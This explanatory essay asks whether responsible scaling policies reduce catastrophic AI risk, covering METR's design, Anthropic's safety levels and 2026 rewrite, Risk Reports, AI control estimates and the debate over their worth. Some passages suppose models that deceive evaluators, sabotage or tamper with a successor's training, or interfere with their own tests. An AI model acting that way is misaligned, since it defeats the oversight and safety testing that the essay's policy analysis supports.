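# Can a Responsible Scaling Policy Reduce Catastrophic AI Risk?

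## What a responsible scaling policy is

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a published set of rules in which an AI company names the dangerous abilities it will look for in its models and the safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Other large developers have since written their own, which they call frontier safety frameworks or preparedness frameworks. Anthropic still described its policy as a voluntary framework when it announced the third version (Anthropic, 2026).

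Much of the thinking behind responsible scaling policies came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was called ARC Evals in 2023. According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published in September of that year, an RSP specifies what level of ability a developer can handle safely with its current protective measures, and when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying models or making them more capable until those measures improve. "Scaling" here includes better tools, better prompting and further training of a finished model, as well as larger training runs.

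According to METR, a good policy has five parts. Limits are the specific findings about a model that would make it unsafe, or possibly unsafe, to go further. Later policies call these capability thresholds. Protections are the measures a developer relies on to contain the danger, and evaluations are the tests that should catch early signs of a model nearing a limit. The response is what the developer does if a model passes a limit and the protections cannot be strengthened quickly. METR wanted companies to be prepared to pause in that case. Accountability covers how outsiders can check that the company is keeping its promises, and how to prevent it from changing the policy hastily or secretly.

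### A worked example: biological weapons

Suppose a developer trains a model that could guide a novice step by step through the laboratory work of making a pathogen. METR thinks someone with enough biological expertise could probably build a dangerous weapon already, and the worry is that a model would make that expertise widely available.

To find out whether it has such a model, the developer has to test for weapons-related skills and test again as the model improves. Anthropic at first tested every three months. In October 2024 it switched to testing after six months of accumulated improvements or a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it made the change because the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test frequently at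 the expense of thoroughness. The company also learns little from a test unless the testers get the model's best work out of it. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for this, such as having the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts.

If the tests reveal the ability, the developer needs two safeguards. First, it must prevent users, including its own staff, from getting the model's help with a weapon, either by making the model reliably refuse or by restricting and monitoring its use. Second, it must secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, well enough that nobody can steal them, because a thief could run the model without the company's restrictions.

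METR attached a different consequence to each failure. A developer that cannot stop misuse does not deploy the model, even internally. A developer that cannot prevent theft secures the weights as well as it can, and builds no more models with that ability until its security is good enough. With both safeguards in place, the developer may continue, which matters because the same knowledge of biology is useful in medical research. People in the field call promises of this kind if-then commitments: if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place before continuing.

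METR also considered capabilities for which no adequate protections yet existed. Its examples were the potential to cause human extinction and the automation of AI research, which could quickly lead to that potential. METR suggested that in such cases a policy might commit the developer to an indefinite pause.

### AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's early policies grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered tiers with stricter requirements for more dangerous models. The term originally applied to both models and safeguards, but from October 2024 it referred only to safeguards. A model that could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon required ASL-3, which had separate standards for deployment and security.

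Anthropic planned four layers of safeguards for deployment. It would vet customers who had a legitimate need for looser restrictions. Classifiers, AI models trained to recognise dangerous content, would screen questions and answers in real time. Slower monitoring would look for what the classifiers had missed, and a response team would find and patch jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's restrictions. The security plans were longer. They included requiring several people to authorise access to model weights and planting fake weights as bait for intruders.

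ASL-3 was never meant to stop every attacker. In May 2025, the month it first put ASL-3 into effect, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the attackers its security had to withstand. It argued that the biological danger came from many people gaining access to a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to give them that access.

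Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still based its levels on the company's promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures that would keep the risk below acceptable levels.

### The policy after the 2026 rewrite

Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026, reasoning that if one company paused alone, it might only let the least careful developers set the pace. Four smaller revisions followed, ending with version 3.4 on 8 July. Anthropic still uses ASLs to label safeguards already in use. It found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models, and now asks what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk.

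The new text centres on a table of four capability thresholds. For each threshold, the table lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and what it thinks every frontier developer (a company building the most capable models) should do.

| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| **Known chemical or biological weapons.** Models give significant help to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. | Keep ASL-3 protections or better. | A strong argument that individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, through the product or with stolen weights. |
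| **Novel chemical or biological weapons.** Models replace the rare specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to make a weapon as deadly as COVID-19 or worse. | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses; identify the likeliest threats and brief policymakers. | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near SL4, a demanding level on a scale from the RAND think tank. |
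| **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** Models have enough access, autonomy and capacity for subterfuge that they could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much likelier. | Describe the models' abilities, their tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk in public reports. | A strong argument that the models will not carry out such sabotage. |
| **Automated research.** Models could replace Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or AI has plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress. | Ambitious security projects, comprehensive logging of internal AI development, alignment assessments, better red-teaming (attacks on its own safeguards), externally reviewed reports. | A strong argument that neither states nor company insiders can use the models for catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves. |

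Anthropic is less confident about the rows near the bottom of the table. It expects, but does not guarantee, that it will keep meeting the industry standard for known weapons and for misaligned models. For automated research, it expects only to lead the industry in risk-reducing practices. The recommended standard for automated research is very demanding because it calls for controls on model use that bind even the company's chief executive.

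The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the February text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". That describes most of the middle column fairly well, but an appendix still contains two conditional promises to delay. The first applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model past the automated research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, in which case it will delay until its own safeguards match theirs. Both promises depend on knowledge about rivals that Anthropic admits it will often lack. Anthropic also says it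 would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

### Risk Reports, the Roadmap and outside review

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all of the company's public models, and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports. For each danger, Anthropic assesses absolute risk, which is the risk its models pose after safeguards, regardless of what other companies do, and explains why the benefits justify that risk. It may also appeal to marginal risk, which is the risk its models add to what other developers' models already pose. If it relies on marginal risk because the risk across the industry is high, it must compare itself with competitors and describe what it did to alert the public and press for regulation.

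The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) spends about sixty pages on misalignment, not counting that chapter's appendix. The chapter's argument rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely. One limitation Anthropic lists is that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, may be more common than the company believes. The chapter also includes Claude's review of the assessment.

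The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals with target dates, on which Anthropic grades itself. The goals are not binding, though the company says it will try not to weaken one merely because it has failed to reach it. The record so far is mixed. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its red-teaming goal early. It reported that an automated system had matched or beaten the best human jailbreak in all 24 comparisons, each pairing one of eight questions with one of three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. In May, it had postponed the first phase of a security project from that month to September to free resources for other security work. On 19 October, it retired its alignment goal, which concerned keeping Claude in line with the document that describes its intended character and principles. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic admits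 that it tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it had intended. The Roadmap has no dated goal for alignment until the company sets a replacement.

GovAI judges both instruments valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Outside review partly remedies this. Anthropic must commission a review when a Risk Report covers a model that the company has concluded is past the automated research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, sees a nearly complete text and publishes its findings. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps govern the company alongside the board, can also require a review of all or part of any Risk Report, though that review may stay private.

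METR published a review of this general kind, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 5 November 2026. METR had access to extensive non-public data and agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

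Five days later, Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing that it had met the automated research threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based the finding on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not consider its newest released model to have crossed the threshold. The policy requires Anthropic to commission an outside review only if a particular model has crossed the threshold or the Trust asks for a review. As the policy is worded, the November finding alone does not trigger this requirement.

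### Who decides

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on what the company develops or releases in light of it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Both bodies must explicitly approve the decision only when an argument from marginal risk plays a major part in it. The Trust also approves the choice of outside reviewers.

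The same two officers propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The staff provide some checks, since at least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Report and anyone on the staff can report a suspected breach anonymously. About once a year an outside party examines whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

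### What counts as a catastrophe

Anthropic uses the term "catastrophic risk" for the gravest harms that advanced AI might cause. Its examples are threats to humanity's existence and "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Harm on that scale could happen in quite different ways.

Misuse means that a person uses a model to do harm, such as a novice who gets its help with a pathogen. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. For example, a model working inside an AI company might quietly tamper with the training of its successor. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, makes much the same distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He ties misuse to the safeguards a developer installs and tests. He ties loss of control to how carefully the developer trains a model, how well it can see inside the model, and whether it will hold the model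 back. Misuse and misalignment are both technical risks because the harm comes from a particular model.

Structural risk arises from the incentives and relations among many actors, and it can cause harm even if no model malfunctions and nobody misuses one. For example, each firm in an economy might replace its workers with AI systems because its competitors are doing so. Every system would do what its owner asked, and a test of any single model would find nothing wrong. But after some years, most people would have no wage to bargain with and little influence over governments that no longer depended on their work or taxes.

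Anthropic's definition is broad enough to include such an outcome, and its text on automated research mentions "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". But the safeguards listed beside that threshold deal with theft, malicious users and insiders, and models with dangerous goals. A developer could have all of these safeguards working and still lawfully sell the systems that disrupt the balance of power. The Roadmap comes closer to addressing this problem, with a plan for Anthropic to publish, by 15 January 2027, either a proposal for how governments could address the speed of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against one.

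People who have studied these policies disagree on how much they can reduce catastrophic risk. Supporters argue that such a policy makes a company build safeguards before it needs them and gives lawmakers tested practices to draw on. Critics with a background in risk management say the thresholds are vague and the risks unmeasured, and they fear that the policies reassure the public without protecting it. Others argue that no company can restrain itself for long while its rivals do not. Some think people could lose their influence over the economy and the state even if every model met its maker's safety standards. Some also expect that humans and AI systems would still have reasons to fight, because neither could trust the other to keep a bargain once power had shifted.

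## The case that scaling policies can cut catastrophic risk

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom METR credits with much of the content and design of the responsible scaling policy (RSP) idea, wrote in October 2023 that a very good RSP, implemented effectively, could perhaps cut risk tenfold. No company had such a policy at the time, and Christiano said only that Anthropic's, then about a month old, reduced risk meaningfully. His tenfold figure also assumed regulation and international coordination, which a company cannot provide by itself.

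Much of the argument took place on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post. The forum's *Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023), an index of posts on the subject, lists Christiano with two other supporters, Evan Hubinger and Holden Karnofsky. Hubinger and Karnofsky both disclosed ties to Anthropic. Hubinger was a research scientist there and had helped draft its policy. Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the 2026 rewrite of its policy. Christiano had advised Anthropic on its tests of whether a model could survive and spread on its own.

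### How a policy could lower risk

Christiano thought AI developers lacked the science to deploy superhuman AI without considerable risk, and the security and internal controls even to train it safely. If their protections never improved, he thought, they would eventually have to pause. An RSP was meant to make developers improve their protections, and its supporters described four ways it could reduce risk.

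The most direct argument is that a scaling policy can reduce risk, even if no company ever pauses, by getting a company to build safeguards earlier. Writing the policy makes the company decide which protections to work on next. If it can't release its next model until its security is better, the security team has a strong claim on staff and money. Anthropic later called this an "internal forcing function". Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, explained that the promise need not be ironclad, because a company will work to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard it has publicly associated with safety.

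A policy also makes a pause more likely if safeguards aren't ready in time. Supporters disagree about how much this matters. Christiano counted it among the benefits of even Anthropic's first policy, whereas Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal.

Outsiders can also dispute a policy that names the ability at which a company will stop, whereas they have no way to check a general promise to be careful. Christiano, for example, praised Anthropic's policy for its concrete trigger for ASL-3 and its rule that the board must approve a definition of ASL-4 before the company went past ASL-3. He also called the tests rough, asked for more work on outside checks of security, and wanted independent oversight of changes to the policy. In Habryka and Greenblatt's written dialogue *What’s up with “Responsible Scaling Policies”?* (2023), the researcher Ryan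 Greenblatt thought a written policy would also make it easier for employees to object internally or to blow the whistle.

Finally, governments can learn from what companies have tried. METR expected that good rules would require a huge number of decisions about which tests to run, how often, and which protections to demand for which abilities. Companies could try out answers faster than legislatures, and would train people whom regulators could later hire. Hubinger added that if most developers have already accepted a standard and a few are going ahead without it, the obvious remedy is for the government to make the standard compulsory.

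None of these supporters thought voluntary policies were enough. METR expected them to be insufficient. In October 2023, it edited its post to say more clearly that they were no substitute for regulation, after readers worried that the post might suggest otherwise. Christiano thought a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately.

### A pause with a trigger and an exit

In 2023 many people worried about AI were calling for a pause in development. Hubinger welcomed the pressure but thought the demand was too vague for a company or government to act on. He argued that people who want a pause presumably have some idea of what should end it, and that they should ask companies to write that condition into an RSP, along with the finding that would start the pause. People with no such condition in mind, on his account, want a permanent stop. He sympathised with that position but thought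 it was unrealistic, and that even a permanent stop would most likely come about through RSPs whose conditions nobody could meet.

He also thought companies would find this kind of pause easier to accept than an immediate one, because it would cost them possible future revenue rather than revenue they already have. People who doubt that language models will ever become dangerous can also agree to it, since they expect no model to reach the threshold.

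Hubinger's proposal depends on a distinction between two kinds of test. A capability evaluation measures whether a model could do something if it tried, such as copying itself to other computers. He thought researchers could already do this reliably by training the model further on the task and seeing how well it performed. A safety evaluation measures whether the model would try. For a model too weak to seize power, a capability evaluation is nearly enough, along with protections against theft and misuse. For a stronger model, the developer needs a safety evaluation, and nobody knew how to build one that could rule out deception.

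Hubinger wanted policies to leave an explicit blank at that point. Researchers would fill it once mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, let them tell whether the model was deceiving them. He described one possible path to a good outcome, though he did not predict it, in which governments turn the companies' policies into law and then require such tests. In this scenario, if the science isn't ready when models become capable of taking power, developers cannot proceed, and they move people and money from scaling into interpretability.

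It is harder to specify when a pause should end than when it should begin. In the dialogue with Greenblatt, Habryka doubted that any safety benchmark could withstand billions of dollars of economic pressure, because developers would be working to get their models past it. Greenblatt agreed that tests for when to move forward were very tricky, though he thought reasonably good tests for dangerous abilities were possible. He also thought it quite unlikely that anyone would produce a good interpretability-based safety argument within five years, so requiring one would be close to a ban. That is not an objection for Hubinger, who wanted the pause to last until the science was ready, but a paused company would have strong reasons to rewrite the conditions for resuming.

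### Agreement among people who disagree about the risk

Karnofsky would have preferred much stronger measures. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if companies built advanced AI soon and on roughly the current path. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global pause, backed by regulation, on work toward more capable general models, the hardware most useful for training them, and the algorithms that would improve them. He thought it plausible that pauses should continue for decades, with small steps forward between them.

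Few people shared those views, so Karnofsky looked for something the others could accept. Some thought the dangers were far-fetched. Others thought they were real but expected progress in security and alignment to keep up, partly because better models would help with the research. Still others thought the risk was small enough that staying ahead of other countries mattered more. He argued that all of them could agree that a company should stop if its tests showed a specified danger and its protections could not contain it. Even people who think the danger far-fetched can accept that promise, since they expect never to have to act on it, and it still offers protection to those who are frightened and expect to need it soon.

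METR made the same argument for cases where the tests are accurate enough. Development would then halt where dangerous abilities appear and continue where the fears turn out to be overblown, so both camps would get what their own beliefs recommend. Karnofsky thought the most valuable step was to agree on the need to prepare for a pause at all, since people who had agreed to one condition for pausing could add others later.

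He also worried that pressing for an immediate pause might produce a poor version of it. If a government banned large training runs but left chip production and algorithms alone, progress could be much faster than before once the ban ended or developers found a way round it. Christiano similarly worried that a pause confined to the West might push development into countries with laxer rules. Even so, Karnofsky thought an American moratorium on larger training runs would probably be good if Congress passed it with broad public support.

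Critics replied that Karnofsky was compromising only with people less worried than he was. He agreed, but thought that in 2023 a deal with people who wanted less caution was the most likely way to make progress. Such a deal lasts only as long as the parties agree on whether test results show that a model has met the condition.

### What the tenfold estimate assumes

Christiano's estimate holds only if developers would probably see strong signs of dangerous abilities before a catastrophe. It also requires that realistic safeguards can contain the danger, or that development stops when they clearly can't.

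Supporters tried to ensure early warning by choosing triggers that a model should reach before it could do anything catastrophic. One trigger was what METR calls autonomous replication and adaptation, an AI agent's capacity to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. One person who had promoted this test explained that replicating and adapting in this way was probably easier than almost anything catastrophic, such as designing superhuman weapons or organising a coup.

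Anthropic's version added further safety margins. According to someone who helped draft the method, a task counted as passed even if the model succeeded only one time in ten, after testers gave it good tools, extra training on similar tasks and about $1,000 of computing per task. Christiano put the chance that Anthropic's ASL-3 trigger would come before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90%.

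Greenblatt gave his own estimates for one kind of safeguard, called control, but not for RSPs as a whole. Control means arranging a model's work so that it cannot do serious harm without someone catching it first, even if it tries to. He thought there was about a 70% chance that developers could make a good argument that they had achieved this for early transformative AI, meaning models that could greatly speed up AI research. He guessed that control would cut risk three- to fivefold and make the models perhaps half as useful. Adding adversarial tests and experiments on deliberately misaligned models might cut risk five- to fifteenfold, if people tried really hard. But control becomes less effective as models become more capable, so it could only work for an early period.

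The requirement to stop is the one that most depends on government regulation. METR's design included an escape clause under which a developer might in some scenarios continue scaling if it thought its rivals' scaling was unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other ways to stop them, including intense lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the government that it was using the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. METR included the clause so that careful companies would not simply fall behind careless ones, but it also means that a company could fully comply with its policy and still go ahead with a dangerous model. Christiano's tenfold estimate assumed that the world's governments would close this gap with regulation, including export controls on any country that refused to join.

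### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much each assumption matters. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe without a policy is 10%. The calculation covers only the cases in which the catastrophe would have happened, and the ways the policy could fail to prevent it.

The tests might miss the danger, in which case the policy does nothing. If the tests catch it, the policy still fails when the safeguards are inadequate and the company proceeds anyway. The company may proceed because it chooses to, because it wrongly believes the safeguards are good enough, or because it pauses and then restarts too early. So the three chances don't simply multiply together, since a missed danger is enough by itself to defeat the policy:

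Remaining risk = baseline × [chance missed + (1 − chance missed) × chance safeguards are inadequate × chance the company proceeds anyway]

| Invented case | Danger missed | Safeguards inadequate | Company proceeds anyway | Remaining risk | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tests, always stops | 10% | 50% | 0% | 1.0% | 10-fold |
| Good tests, usually stops | 10% | 50% | 20% | 1.9% | 5.3-fold |
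| Poor tests, usually stops | 40% | 50% | 20% | 4.6% | 2.2-fold |
| Good tests, seldom stops | 10% | 50% | 80% | 4.6% | 2.2-fold |
| Hard alignment, usually stops | 10% | 90% | 20% | 2.6% | 3.8-fold |
| Hard alignment, seldom stops | 10% | 90% | 80% | 7.5% | 1.3-fold |

The share of dangers that the tests miss limits how much a scaling policy can reduce risk, however good the safeguards and however firm the developer's resolve. If the tests miss one danger in ten, the policy can cut risk at most tenfold, and if they miss four in ten, at most 2.5-fold. Christiano's estimate of a tenfold reduction is at such a limit. He said that it reflected the probability of getting the evidence before a catastrophe, given very good implementation, and that the standards would have to classify a system as "unsafe" in more than 90% of the cases where it really was. A tenfold reduction with a miss rate near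 10% therefore leaves almost no room for any other failure.

Below that ceiling, the limiting factor varies. With good tests and a company that seldom stops, perfecting the tests would cut the remaining risk only from 4.6% to 4.0%, while making the company always stop would cut it to 1.0%. With poor tests and a company that usually stops, perfecting the tests would cut risk more than making the company always stop. The difficulty of building safeguards matters most when the company won't wait for them. If it always waits, even very hard alignment takes time and money but adds no risk in this calculation.

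Early work on safeguards can reduce risk even without a pause. For the company that has good tests but seldom stops, suppose the policy prompts enough early work to halve the chance that its safeguards are inadequate, from 50% to 25%. The remaining risk then falls from 4.6% to 2.8%. Karnofsky emphasised this benefit in 2026.

The example overstates the policy's effect in two ways. A company without an RSP would still run some tests and install some safeguards, so part of the reduction would have happened anyway. The calculation also assumes that one company accounts for all of the risk. If that company's models accounted for only a quarter of the 10%, a tenfold cut in its share would leave a total risk of 7.75%. A tenfold cut in the total requires every important developer to be similarly bound.

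### The dispute over the figure

One commenter on Christiano's post called the tenfold claim "wild". The commenter argued that the outcome depends largely on how hard it is to align powerful AI, and that society's effort is unlikely to be only just enough. If alignment is easy, things will probably go well anyway, and if it is very hard, even perfect tests would lead to a pause of at most a few years, which would not be enough. The commenter guessed that even a strong international treaty would cut the chance of catastrophe only from about 60% to about 50%, but withdrew that estimate in March 2026.

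Christiano replied that a very good RSP would keep development paused for much longer if alignment turned out to be extremely difficult. By then developers would have years of experience with dangerous systems, and a company claiming that it alone had solved the problem would face extreme scrutiny. He thought that if a $10 trillion industry were paused over safety, people could do about a thousand times more work on alignment than in a low-effort world, and carefully restricted AI systems could add much more. Even if nobody solved the problem, he saw perhaps a 50% chance of holding off for many years, during which other technologies or institutions might change the situation.

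His main worry was implementation. He thought most of the risk came from failing to manage dangers after they appeared, and less from failing to notice them. In terms of the worked example, he expected the tests to be good but was unsure whether anyone would stop.

Part of the disagreement was about what "very good" meant. The commenter had pictured a policy near the best anyone could realistically hope for. Christiano had pictured one with political support approaching what a global moratorium would need, though still significantly less. Another participant pointed out that national regulation may have cut the harm from nuclear power and medicines by a factor of ten or more. The commenter conceded that strong regulation could have large effects, but raised their estimate of the risk reduction only from a factor of about 1.15 to about 1.25.

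Christiano and the commenter still disagreed about how much a vast increase in effort would achieve. The commenter at first doubted that a thousandfold increase had much more than a 5% chance of changing the outcome, but later thought 20% was reasonable. Christiano strongly disagreed that so much effort and a pause of many years would do so little. Neither had data to settle the question, and the commenter asked whether anyone knew of serious work on how hard alignment was likely to be.

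Greenblatt's view fell between theirs. He agreed with most of Christiano's argument but was less optimistic about a tenfold reduction, and thought that "maybe 5x seems pretty doable". He also put the baseline risk higher, so he did not expect RSPs to bring it down to 1%. He worried that models might interfere with their own evaluations, but thought developers could mostly deal with this by first checking whether a model was capable of it. In a later comment on the dialogue, he was more cynical, writing that companies probably wouldn't pause unilaterally, so the hope for voluntary policies had to lie in building consensus or motivating work on countermeasures.

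Christiano did not claim that a tenfold reduction would make AI development safe. He thought it reasonable to complain that a private company imposing a 1% risk of extinction was not "responsible", and suggested that the name "responsible scaling policy" might therefore be wrong. He added that a more pessimistic person could think the risk of a global catastrophe would stay above 10% even if every developer had a very good RSP.

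Christiano also limited the kinds of harm the estimate covered. He had elsewhere put a 15% probability on humanity ruining its future in some other way during a period of very rapid technological change, for example by driving itself crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments. When a reader asked whether a very good RSP would also cut those risks tenfold, he said he did not think an RSP could address them, and that very few AI policies would. Adding his 15% to the invented 10% in the worked example gives a total of 25%, and cutting the 10% to 1% would reduce that total to 16%.

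## The case that they are weak risk management and give false assurance

We can know that a policy cuts risk tenfold without knowing how much risk remains or whether the people exposed to it would accept that much. Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, raised this objection in the autumn of 2023, soon after the first RSP appeared. He had been helping to write AI standards alongside risk managers from industries such as cars and medical devices. He approved of the rigorous tests in RSPs and the requirements a company must meet before it continues. But he thought the policies left out most of what other hazardous industries use alongside such features, and that they understated the danger. He expected them to do more harm than good by default.

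### What a nuclear plant must show

Nuclear plant designers start with a risk limit that someone else has set. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a reactor design to keep the calculated frequency of core damage, in which the fuel overheats and may melt, to at most once in 10,000 years. American utilities ask for once in 100,000 years, and the best plants now running achieve about once in a million years.

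The engineers then search systematically for anything that could start an accident, including events that have never happened at a plant. For each one, they estimate how often it will occur and how likely each defence is to fail. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a plant loses outside power once every 20 years, that its backup generators fail one time in 1,000, and that its staff fail to restore power in time in one case out of ten. The yearly chance of core damage by this route is:

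1/20 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/200,000

The engineers add up the results for all the routes they have found, allowing for single causes, such as a flood, that could disable several defences at once. If the total is above the limit, they improve the defences until it falls below. The regulator checks the work and can refuse a licence.

This method, called probabilistic risk assessment, dates from the 1970s, when the industry had had too few accidents for anyone to measure how often reactors melt down. But engineers could measure how often pumps, valves and operators fail, and work out from those rates how often a meltdown would happen.

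### The same steps in a scaling policy

An RSP has no equivalent of the regulator's limit. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, but not how likely a catastrophe becomes once such a model exists, or how likely it remains after the company installs its safeguards. Until 2026, Anthropic promised to keep catastrophic risk below acceptable levels, but it never defined "acceptable" with a figure. Campos argued that a company without a figure can change what counts as acceptable, and that people whose lives are at stake should know how much risk they bear and for what benefit. He suggested that a limit could be, for example, a 1% chance of killing more than 1% of people. Many would find that figure appalling, but stating it would let them object.

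The early policies also started from a short list of dangers. Campos found no procedure in them for discovering others, or for catching dangers that arise when several of a model's abilities combine. He objected that Anthropic's first policy dismissed risks from misaligned models as speculative with little argument. He wrote that in risk management the company has to show that the risk is low, so uncertainty counts against it.

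Tests of a model's abilities supply only one link in the kind of chain that the nuclear engineers calculate. Campos wanted a panel of risk managers, AI experts and forecasters to estimate the other links for a model at ASL-3. They would estimate the yearly chance that China, Russia or North Korea steals the model and, if one does, how likely the model is to leak and how likely someone is to use it for a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. He wanted the method and results to be public, and would have kept the tests to monitor whether the estimates still held.

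Under the first RSP, Anthropic wrote the rules, ran the tests and decided what the results meant. It has since added outside review in some circumstances, but a reviewer can only publish a disagreement, and Anthropic still decides whether to go ahead.

### Thresholds as yearly probabilities

In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compared Anthropic's policy with British government guidance. They called the policy a commendable first step, but recommended that companies supply the missing limit by defining their safety levels in terms of the yearly probability of a catastrophe.

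These numbers come from the limits that governments and industry bodies set for "societal risk", meaning single events that kill many people. These limits are often stricter than those for isolated deaths. For events that kill at least 1,000 people, which was Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe at the time, one survey found maximum tolerances between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 billion per year. The levels regulators consider broadly acceptable are generally a hundred times lower.

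Anderson-Samways and colleagues tentatively suggested that a company pick its ASL-4 threshold from the maximum range and set its ASL-3 threshold a hundred times lower. A company that chose 1 in 10,000 for ASL-4 would have an ASL-3 threshold of 1 in a million. It would compare these thresholds with the risk before safeguards to determine when it needed stronger protection. It would then have to add protection until the risk fell below a limit it had fixed in advance.

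They also wanted companies to measure AI's added risk in absolute terms. Anthropic's tentative ASL-4 threshold for misuse was relative. A model would reach it when AI misuse posed about as much risk in some field, such as biosecurity, as all other sources combined. Some research puts the existing risk of a biological catastrophe at around 1 in 100 per year. On that figure, a model could add almost another 1 in 100 per year before it counted as ASL-4, about a hundred times the loosest tolerance in the survey. A relative threshold also loosens as the existing risk grows, and it lets a company choose whichever estimate of that risk suits it.

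The loosest limit in the range they offered is a million times the strictest. Choosing a limit within that range means deciding how much danger the public should accept, and they thought a government agency or an industry body should eventually set the standard for everyone.

### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

Defenders of RSPs reasonably reply that risks without precedent are hard to quantify. Engineers can measure how often a generator fails, but nobody knows how often a novice with a model's help would succeed in making a pathogen. Unlike a flood, a thief or a deceptive model would also look for the weakest defence. Anderson-Samways and colleagues accepted that some of these risks are hard to quantify even by subjective judgement, and were content for companies to use qualitative thresholds alongside quantitative ones.

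Numerical risk estimates can also give false assurance. Campos quoted Richard Feynman, a physicist who helped investigate the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, warning against treating past survival as proof of safety. Feynman also found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. A company with a product to sell could similarly underestimate its risks.

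Even so, a rough estimate can show that a risk is too high if it is far enough above the limit. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Hubinger, who now leads Anthropic's alignment work, wrote in 2026 that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was above 10%. A 10% chance spread evenly over ten years is slightly more than 1% a year, or about a hundred times the loosest tolerance for an accident that kills 1,000 people. Hubinger was guessing about AI in general, not estimating the risk from Claude. But even if his figure were ten times too high, the risk would still be about ten times the limit.

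Anthropic's Risk Reports address another part of the complaint. Earlier policies mostly relied on whether a model had passed a test. The reports give an overall assessment, which is an improvement because outsiders such as METR can dispute its conclusion.

But Anthropic still states its main conclusions about misalignment in words such as "unlikely" and "very unlikely". One reader may take "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 20 and another 1 in 10,000. On the think tank's proposed scale, the first would be intolerable and the second just about permissible. A reactor designer also knows the acceptable limit before calculating the risk, whereas Anthropic estimates the risk first and then explains why the benefits justify it. Risk Reports therefore supply much of the risk assessment that Campos found missing in 2023, but they don't supply a limit to judge it against.

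### What outside graders found

SaferAI has turned Campos's objections into a scoring system. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades twelve companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A policy scores 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the practice, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) explained of an earlier round. It scores 100% if its treatment of the practice is exemplary.

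Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated that a company adopting the best practice found among the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
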